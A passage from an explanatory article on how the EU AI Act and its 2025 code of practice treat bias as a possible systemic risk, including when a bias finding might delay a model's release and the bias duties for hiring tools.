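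Some of the backlash Christiano feared has arrived, and it is directed at the values that companies put into their chatbots rather than at alignment research. He wanted people to make roughly that distinction, although the backlash has also affected researchers who work on stereotypes.

### The EU's wider definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what it calls systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risks include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination, and the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias as one way such models can do damage.

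A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Every company that signs its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bias is not one of the four, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They must judge that the risks they find are acceptable before they put a model on the market.

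The EU therefore comes closer than the other public bodies to letting a bias result delay a model's release. However, the result would have to be serious enough to count as systemic, and the developer initially makes that judgment. A few outputs that assume a doctor is a man would not qualify, but a model that marked down women when many employers used it to screen applicants would be much more likely to.

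The Act also classifies hiring tools as a high-risk use of AI, and their developers will have to examine the data they use for bias. That duty depends on the system's purpose, so it would apply whether the prejudice came from web text, human raters or somewhere else.
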